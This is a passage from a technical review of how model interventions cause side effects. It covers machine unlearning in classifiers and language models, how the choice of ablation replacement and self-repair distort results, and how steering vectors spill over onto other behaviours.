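Another common unlearning method trains the model on random labels for the forgotten examples. Dolgova and Stich analyse it for logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. Without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), the score for a retained example differs from the retrained model's score by

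$$\alpha_q^\top (z_T - z_0), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F\, x_q$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the model's scores on the forgotten examples before and after unlearning, and the rows of $X_F$ are those examples' feature vectors. The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe the part of $x_q$ that is a combination of these vectors. The change on the forgotten examples thus passes to other examples in proportion to their overlap with the forgotten ones.

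Their third proposition adds ordinary training on the whole retain set. As weight decay goes to zero, the scores on retained examples converge to exactly those of the retrained model. However, a new input can mix retained and forgotten feature vectors, $x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$, and its score is still off by $-\langle \theta_{\text{retrain}}, X_F^\top v_F \rangle$. Checking only the retain set would therefore show no damage, although the model may answer new questions close to the target less well. A test's near neighbours should be questions that aren't in the retain set.

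Dolgova and Stich then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, and made it unlearn half of the photos of couches. The table shows the percentage of photos it classified correctly:

| Method | Deleted couches | Remaining couches | New couches | All new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
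| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| SalUn | 67.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

After gradient ascent, the model scored only 2.5 points lower than a retrained model across all new photos, but 18.6 points lower on new couches and 33.1 points lower on the remaining couches. It recognised deleted and remaining couches about equally well, so the forgetting was barely selective. SalUn, which here trains on random labels but updates only selected weights, caused somewhat more forgetting than plain random labelling and did more damage to recognition of the remaining couches.

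Dolgova and Stich's method, the local teacher, replaces the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on the 1,000 retained photos most similar to the deleted ones. Performance on the remaining couch photos fell 2.2 points with this method and 11.4 with random labels, although both methods can change every weight. The methods also used different optimisers, but switching optimiser didn't improve the older methods. Some of the damage near a target can therefore come from what the engineer trains the model to output for the forgotten examples, even if the same weights are open to change.

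The pattern was similar for five other classes and for a different network trained on photos of house numbers. All of these experiments used image classifiers.

### Closeness in language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They measured how far each retained example was from the forget set in the model's representations, then compared the model's answers before and after unlearning. The answers that changed most were those to the examples closest to the forget set.

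They used this finding to reduce the damage by sampling the closest retained examples more often during unlearning. On a benchmark of facts about real people, the retain score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 61.6 to 67.7 under one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 under another. The forget score changed by at most half a point. The ranking of examples by distance hardly changed during training (the rank correlation across steps was 0.998), so an engineer can compute it once, before the intervention.

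A lemma in a paper on unlearning linked facts suggests that some spillover is unavoidable. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, consider a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ that moves the representation $z_i$ of a forgotten prompt by $\Delta z_i$. For another prompt $j$,

$$\lVert \Delta z_j \rVert \ge \lVert \Delta z_i \rVert - L\, \lVert z_j - z_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

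where $L$ limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary from one prompt to another. Suppose $\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert$ is 1 and $L \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$ is 4. A prompt at a distance of 0.1 must then move by at least 0.6, and every prompt closer than 0.25 must move at least a little.

The lemma applies to any small weight change anywhere in the model. But $L$ is unknown for real language models, so the affected region could be tiny. A representation can also shift without changing the answer.

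### Models with different degrees of entanglement

Close examples may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as how well the model already knew them. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by varying entanglement itself, using six 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models trained with different amounts of selective gradient masking.

This technique comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* and is a form of gradient routing, which controls which weights each training example can update. In each of the 16 layers, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then treated the training text in three ways:

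- For biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, the whole model makes its predictions as usual. The training code then sets the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the article.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, the code sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the model has to learn to manage without them.
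- For the remaining 90% of the other articles, training is normal.

The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations instead of the weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this disrupts learning more and still lets some of the unwanted knowledge into weights not reserved for it. Masking gradients at the weights is also fairly tolerant of labelling errors, because unlabelled examples of the target topic mostly update the reserved weights anyway.

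Engineers normally use such methods so they can delete the reserved weights after training, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to unwanted behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. Wybitul and colleagues instead kept the reserved weights and used masking only to control entanglement. They applied masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training steps and used ordinary training for any steps before that.

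To check that this worked, Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. By three measures of distance, the two groups moved further apart as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Articles on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry also moved away from the rest, but a third to a quarter as far. They suspect this is because those articles contain some biology.

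They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods, without giving the methods any information about the reserved weights. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and RMU are the methods of those names in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The comparison is at equal forgetting, where the prediction loss on biology has risen by 0.4:

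| Method | Loss on retained text: most entangled model relative to the least entangled | Loss on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as large | About 4 times as large |
| RMU | About 4 times as large | No clear order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as large, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |

"Loss" here means the rise in prediction loss during unlearning. Under WGA, the models fell into two groups, and those masked for at least 60% of training did better. Under RMU, the one exception was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well as the least entangled models.

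WDR uses no biology text during unlearning, which may be why entanglement affected its results less. The method mattered more than entanglement did, and RMU damaged retained text only about a hundredth as much as WDR. A large loss after WDR and a small one after RMU would therefore be weak evidence of how entangled a model is.

Wybitul and colleagues note that masking may also have changed other things. The most obvious is location, since masking concentrates biology in a few heads and neurons. LACUNA has a similar ambiguity, because it stores information about forgotten and retained people in separate weights. Still, the masking experiment shows that the same data and algorithm can cause several times as much damage in one model as in another.

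### Abilities that suffer when memorised text is removed

Abilities that seem to have little in common can also share structure. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model used to recite memorised text, then tested which other abilities it had lost.

Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change in some direction. A direction that many texts depend on has high curvature on average. A direction that matters only to a few texts has low average curvature, even if those few depend on it heavily. For each weight matrix $W$, they averaged the products of the incoming activations to get a matrix $A$, and did the same with the gradients at the output to get $G$. With $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$, and $u_i$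 and $\lambda_i$ for those of $G$, the weights split into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of memorised training passages that the model continued word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

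| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged some skills and facts much more than others. On one school mathematics problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives, among the rarest facts, fell by 78% of its original level. An engineer who removed memorised text and tested only reasoning would probably miss that the model could no longer name an obscure athlete's team.

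Measurements on the unedited model give some evidence that arithmetic and rare facts suffered because they share structure with memorised text, rather than because they are fragile and would fail after any change of this size. Arithmetic problems activated the low-curvature components relatively strongly, as memorised text did, whereas questions with a supplied text activated them less. The abilities that activated these components more strongly also suffered more after the edit.

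Merullo and colleagues nevertheless call their explanation speculative, since rarely used components could perform precise arithmetic as well as store memorised answers. A narrower edit might also have preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability.

The same kind of edit had the opposite side effect in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels randomised. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Memorised random labels don't help it recognise other images, so there was less to lose by removing them.

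### Telling shared structure from a wrong location

If damage comes from shared structure, it should be worst close to the target, and it should persist even at the best location the engineer can find. Closeness alone doesn't settle the matter, because a gradient-based intervention produces the same pattern wherever the engineer applies it. In the linear model, if the engineer can change only a set $S$ of the weights, the prediction for $x_q$ moves in proportion to

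$$\sum_{k \in S} x_{q,k}\, x_{f,k}$$

This is still an inner product, but only over the chosen weights. Take a model with two weights and a forgotten example $x_f = (0.8, 0.6)$. The table shows how far the prediction for each of two neighbours moves for every unit of change on the forgotten example:

| Weights changed | Neighbour A, $(0, 1)$ | Neighbour B, $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.96 |
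| First only | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The damage to neighbour A depends entirely on which weights change, and changing only the first weight avoids it. Neighbour B uses both weights in much the same way as the forgotten example, so changing either one to remove that example also damages B. A retain term could protect B by changing the two weights in opposite directions, in the proportions $(0.8, -0.6)$. To have the same effect on the target, this change would need to be about 3.6 times as large as the plain gradient step, so it might disturb other examples. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) addresses the same problem in image models by choosing weights that matter for the forget set but can be changed with as little disturbance as possible to similar retained examples.

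To test for closeness, the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model on the forget set and on the test questions, and record the activations at some layer.
2. Calculate the cosine between each test question's activation and the average for the forget set, and sort the questions into groups by similarity.
3. Intervene, then measure the damage in each group.
4. Repeat the intervention with an unrelated target, at equal effect on that target, and check whether the damage moves with it.

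The last step helps distinguish shared structure from fragile knowledge. Su and colleagues found that some Wikipedia topics were more vulnerable than others when the model unlearned something else. If questions about other basketball players fail just as often after the engineer removes a fact about a chemist, closeness to the athlete doesn't explain those failures. Dolgova and Stich also suggest a low-compute preview, in which the engineer takes one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the model and compares the drop in accuracy across the similarity groups.

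To test for persistence, the engineer compares the suspected location with control locations at equal effect on the target, and measures the damage at the best one with fresh questions. The two tests together suggest different explanations:

| Where the damage falls | It persists at the best location found | It shrinks at another location |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly close to the target | Shared structure is likely | The first location was a poor place to intervene, though it may still take part in the mechanism |
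| On close and distant abilities alike | The method or its strength is the likely problem | The first location probably serves unrelated abilities too |

Suppose that removing the athlete's sport at the suspected location lowers scores by 12 points on other basketball players and 1 point on chemistry, and that doing the same at 19 control locations lowers the basketball score by 11 to 15 points. The damage then gives no reason to reject or prefer the suspected location. The engineer should also try a different training objective before attributing the damage to shared structure, because the local teacher removed most of the damage to the remaining couches without a change of location.

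## Damage caused by the way a component is ablated

An engineer who ablates an attention head has to replace its output with something, because the later layers still need an input. The same head can seem important or unimportant depending on the replacement. An unsuitable replacement can also disrupt the later layers and damage other abilities, even if the head is the right place to intervene.

### Four replacements

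Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal output on the text $x$, and let $a$ be the value that replaces it. The common choices are:

| Ablation | Formula | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | The whole output, including any part that is the same for every text | A value that the component may never produce |
| Mean | $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X)]$ | The variation between texts | A blend that may match no real text |
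| Resample | $a = A(x')$ for a random text $x'$ | The connection to the current text | Information about a different text |
| Optimal | $a = a^*$, the constant that changes the model's predictions least | The variation between texts | As little as any constant can add, on the texts used to choose it |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between the first two by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation from it:

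$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. A head that adds nearly the same vector to every text will therefore seem unimportant under mean ablation, but it may seem essential under zero ablation if later layers depend on that vector.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the current text, and only the damage from this loss shows what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the text as a different one or puts the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

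A small example shows how much the replacement can matter. Suppose a head outputs a single number $z$, which is 5 for basketball players and 3 for other athletes, and the two groups are equally common. A later layer converts it into the probability that the athlete plays basketball:

$$P(\text{basketball}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3(z-4)}}$$

This gives 0.95 for basketball players and 0.05 for the others. Another neuron chooses between singular and plural verbs, and it uses $z$ only as a constant boost. It chooses the plural if $g + z > 2.5$, where $g$ is 0 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones. The table shows what happens under each ablation, with loss measured as minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer:

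| Ablation | $z$ | Accuracy on sport | Average loss on sport | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 6.00 | 50% |
| Mean | 4 | 50% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Resample | 3 or 5 at random | 50% | 1.55 | 100% |
| Optimal | 4 | 50% | 0.69 | 100% |

Every ablation reduces accuracy on sport to chance. Zero ablation also removes the boost, so the model uses a singular verb with every plural subject, and it makes the predicted probability of basketball almost zero for every person. An engineer who used only zero ablation might conclude that the head handles grammar. The verb neuron does depend on the boost, but any constant of about the right size would work.

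### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson define a component's importance by the best performance the model could achieve without it. They measure how far a constant $a$ moves the model's predictions:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x, a), M(x))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta(a)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal prediction, $M(x, a)$ is the prediction after the replacement, and $L$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the current text can have a smaller effect than $a^*$. A random replacement, as in resampling, has an effect equal to the average of $\Delta(a)$ over the values it might take, which can't be lower than the minimum. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the current text either, any effect beyond $\Delta(a^*)$ must come from spoofing. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

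They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and stop just before the name of the one who receives something. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and Mary hands over an apple, the model should name John as the recipient. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This disturbs little besides the names, but it works only for tasks where someone can write such matching sentences.

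| Ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the effect of zero ablation and about two thirds of the effect of mean ablation.

Li and Janson also reran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, hiding the subject of each sentence with an optimal constant instead of random noise. For attention layers at the last token, the strongest tracing effect rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average around layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Some of the spread of effects across layers in ordinary causal tracing may therefore come from the noise.

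Measuring side effects this way requires choosing the texts for fitting $a^*$ carefully. Fitting the constant only on questions about sport minimizes damage to the model's answers about sport, but does nothing to limit damage to its grammar. Fitting on a broad sample of text would be fairer. Even if $a^*$ has little effect on predictions, it may not resemble anything the component normally produces.

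Several later papers have kept to the simpler methods, using a second one as a check. *Beyond Importance* (2026) repeated a zero-ablation analysis of factual recall in GPT-2 small using mean ablation. The first MLP layer still ranked highest and the main contrast kept its sign, but the size of the contrast depended on the replacement value. *Thinking Sparks!* found mean ablation of little use for comparing two groups of heads, because ablating either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. It therefore relied on zero ablation, treated the results only as evidence of what the model needs when a head is removed completely, and left optimal ablation to future work.

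The choice of replacement values matters more in some tests than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) located the components behind individual predictions. When it ablated those components, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other. When it kept only those components and ablated everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation but 3% under resampling. Zero ablation inflated the survival rate because it also removed the components that normally push against the prediction. The choice can also change which localization method looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when the test swapped activations between texts did much worse when it used zeros.

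### Activations outside the normal range

Even a replacement made entirely of normal values can create a combination that the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for interventions that copy some coordinates from one activation into another. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ and the second of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the origin is

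$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

This is 41% further out than any normal activation. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured three common interventions on real models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping learned directions between inputs. All three moved activations further from the distribution of normal activations than samples of normal activations were from each other.

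Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, a change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ has no effect. A later layer may also respond only to the sign of a value, so moving it from 3 to 1 changes nothing, even if 1 never normally occurs alongside the other values.

A shift does harm when it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three neurons is active, and otherwise to class B. They then add the average difference between the classes to the activations of class B, a standard way of turning B into A:

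| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second type | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either type | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first type, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second type, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The first type of B becomes A through neuron 3, which is inactive for every normal input, so this change isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises A. A researcher who looked only at the result would miss this and count both interventions as successes. Pathways like the one through neuron 3 can also stay inactive until the context changes.

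As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by normal activations of class A. In their example, this stops the first type of B from becoming A, which they take as confirmation that the abnormal pathway was responsible. The result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the move also stops the second type of B from becoming A, and that type had worked through neuron 1, which is part of the normal mechanism. Both altered activations move to the average of the two class A activations, which activates none of the neurons. Since the network wouldn't recognise even this average as A, mean ablation can also give later layers an input that they handle badly.

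Their main remedy applies to interventions that swap learned directions. While the directions are being learned, an extra loss keeps the altered activation $\hat{h}$ close to $h_{CL}$, the average of normal activations that already have the intended values:

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

On a Llama-based model, a small weight on this loss brought the activations closer to normal without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version restricted to the relevant directions cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was at least 99.7% in both cases. The learned directions also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and harmful shifts and that they cannot reliably tell the two apart. They tested the restricted version only in simple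 synthetic settings, and neither version is designed for plain ablation.

### Self-repair

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is. Self-repair has the opposite effect, because later layers compensate for the ablated component. This compensation happens during the same run of the model, with the weights unchanged, whereas the zebra finches recovered over hours and days.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing two effects on the logit, the score a token gets before the model converts scores into probabilities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit. The total effect of ablating it also includes every later component's response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

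$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they resampled an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and had earlier been suggested as the reason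 models learn to compensate.

Ablation understates a component's importance when a later component counteracts it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, on ordinary text and in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. For some tokens the later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

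Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream according to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. For a head in the last layer, with $S$ and $S'$ for the scale before and after ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

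If a logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% of tokens under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this only a rough guide.

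Some self-repair may come from a process that also runs in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer partly reverses the previous one in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' outputs. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output made the next layer add something similar to it, most strongly in early layers. The researchers caution that such extreme changes take the model outside its normal range, and that this compensation may be unrelated to the usual corrections. Those corrections were absent in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda found self-repair, so they can't be the whole explanation.

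Self-repair can mislead an engineer about side effects as well as importance. If later heads replace most of what the ablated head contributed to the target behaviour, the engineer may ablate more heads until the behaviour disappears. The damage from ablating those extra heads then makes the original head look like a poor choice. Self-repair may also preserve the target behaviour better than another ability that uses the same head, so the head would seem to matter mainly for that other ability.

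### Checks to run

Before blaming the location for damage after an ablation, the engineer can run four checks:

1. Repeat the ablation with zeros, means and resampled values, and with an optimal constant if the compute allows. Resampling is noisy, so average over many source texts. McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt.
2. Ablate at least 19 random sets of components of the same size and type, with the same kind of replacement.
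3. Record the residual stream after the ablation and measure how far each activation is from the nearest normal one. Divide the average by the same distance between normal activations from different texts. A ratio well above 1 means that later layers are receiving unusual input.
4. Calculate the direct effect and compare it with the total effect. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the LayerNorm scale at its normal value during the ablation.

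The results separate problems with the method from problems with the location:

| Result | Points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros cause damage, but means and resampled values cause little | Method | Zeros add a foreign signal or remove a constant that later layers need |
| Random sets of the same size cause as much damage | Method | Ablating that many components is harmful almost anywhere |
| Damage follows the distance from normal activations, whatever the location | Method | Later layers are responding to unusual input |
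| The target barely changes despite a large direct effect | Method | Self-repair is hiding the component's role |
| Every replacement causes similar damage, random sets cause much less, and activations stay near normal | Location | The component probably serves the damaged ability |

When an ablation damages only one ability, that is some evidence that the method isn't disrupting the model in general. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for small groups of attention heads that a model needs for one capability, such as mathematics. Setting the outputs of as few as five heads to zero lowered scores on the target capability by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. If the zeros had disrupted the later layers in general, the unrelated tasks would probably have suffered too. Zeros could still exaggerate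 the loss in mathematics, as they did for verbs in the invented example. Repeating the ablation with the heads' mean outputs in place of zeros would test that.

An ablation method can pass these checks and still damage other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five models for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition and science questions. Ablating a circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks usually hurt its task more than ablating random components of the same number and type. The losses under zero and mean ablation were closely correlated ($r = 0.97$). Yet with one of their two search methods, zero-ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zero-ablating another task's circuit. With mean ablation, the difference was 1.6 points.

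The circuits overlapped heavily because they shared many MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the ablation became much more selective, and the gap under zero ablation grew to 29.4 points. Changing the replacement value, by contrast, had made little difference to the damage on other tasks.

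## Reading the side effects of steering

Steering leaves every component in place and adds a vector to the residual stream, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a replacement for a removed component's output. But its side effects can come from the vector's direction, its length, the layer and tokens that receive it, or the model itself. The engineer has to rule out the other sources before blaming the direction for a drop in accuracy.

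### Building a steering direction

Most steering vectors are differences of means. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, wrote about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour, with one prompt that brings it out and one that suppresses it. They recorded the activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt in one layer, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one:

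$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \left[h(x_p^+) - h(x_p^-)\right], \qquad v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert}$$

While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activation $h$ at every token with $h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of an activation in that layer. A strength $\alpha$ of 0.05 moves an activation by about 5% of its usual length.

The average keeps everything that differs consistently between the two sets of prompts, including things the engineer never meant to vary. Suppose the activations have a direction $t$ for the intended trait and a perpendicular direction $c$ for long answers, and the prompts that bring out the trait also tend to call for long answers. If the sets differ by 3 along $t$ and by 1 along $c$, then

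$$v = \frac{3t + c}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95\,t + 0.32\,c$$

and every push towards the trait also lengthens the answers. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The engineer needs pairs that differ in the trait but not in length.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, suspect that their own vectors had this fault. They trained probes and steering vectors on pairs of sentences that did or didn't mention a topic such as yoga or coffee. The probes classified every sentence correctly, but making a model mention the topic took large edits with either kind of vector. Bhalla and colleagues think the vectors had picked up accidental regularities in the sentences.

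An engineer can sometimes remove an unwanted part afterwards. A 2026 workshop paper from the Munich research centre MCML searches for a single direction $d$ that accounts for a steering vector's harm to safety, and subtracts it:

$$v' = v - (d \cdot v)\,d$$

This undid much of the harm and preserved the intended effect, so most of that side effect came from a separable part of the vector.

The recipe produces a vector even when the behaviour has no single direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that steering worked on average but often had the opposite of the desired effect on individual samples. Steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed the same way, which an engineer can check before steering.

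### Strength, layer and tokens

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how steering strength affected the answers of two Gemma models. They steered towards 500 concepts and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Raising the strength lowered instruction-following for every method. The concept score more or less kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. Steering too hard in an early layer can therefore reduce both the intended effect and the general quality of the answers, even with a good direction.

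A steering strength that is mild in one model can ruin the output of another. Ong and colleagues raised the strength of each vector until the text began to degenerate, meaning that it became repetitive or its perplexity under the original model rose by more than 20%. The limits were between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Bhalla and colleagues compare methods within a model using the relative size of the edit, $\lVert x' - x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after the edit.

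The choice of layer can matter just as much. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models whose system prompts told them to lie or be dismissive back towards honesty or compassion. The best layer for compassion in Llama-3.3-70B was layer 29 of 80, and steering beyond layer 30 at high strengths severely reduced coherence. In Qwen3.6-27B the best layer was 32 of 64, so the best layer doesn't carry over between models, even as a share of depth.

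The choice of tokens mattered too. These are scores out of 100 for Llama with a fixed steering vector:

| Target | Tokens steered | Target score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None | 24 | 94 |
| Honesty | Response only | 38 | 91 |
| Honesty | Prompt and response | 75 | 89 |
| Compassion | None | 25 | 88 |
| Compassion | Response only | 62 | 93 |
| Compassion | Prompt and response | 78 | 87 |

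For honesty, steering only the response lowers coherence by 3 points instead of 5, but it raises honesty by only 14 points instead of 51, so it loses more coherence for each point of honesty gained. Herbster and colleagues think that steering the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

### A matrix of side effects

Most tests of steering check a handful of other abilities. Ong and colleagues instead steered towards one behaviour at a time and measured 67, including asking clarifying questions, using analogies and refusing borderline requests. They did this on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, in five steps:

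1. Steer towards behaviour $i$ at five strengths, all within the range where the text stays intact.
2. Generate four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts, drawn from six settings such as coding and emotional support.
3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt $p$ and measured behaviour $j$, fit a straight line through the 20 scores, and average the slopes over prompts.
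5. Test whether the average slope differs from zero, with a correction for the thousands of pairs tested.

Let $y_k$ be the score of the $k$-th answer to a prompt, $a_k$ the strength behind that answer and $\bar a$ the average strength. The slope for prompt $p$ is

$$b_p = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{20} (a_k - \bar a)\, y_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{20} (a_k - \bar a)^2}$$

and the average of $b_p$ over the 96 prompts is $M_{ij}$, the entry for this pair of behaviours in the cross-effect matrix.

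The total change in score across the usable range is $\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$, where $w_i$ is the width of the range. If the fitted score for giving examples is 2.0 at one end of the range and 2.4 at the other, $\Delta_{ij}$ is 0.4.

Some vectors failed to change even the behaviour they targeted. Ong and colleagues dropped these as sources, leaving 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen, but still measured all 67 behaviours.

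Side effects were common. Of the pairs tested, 33% showed a significant effect on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen, so a typical vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest change on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. On the same model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

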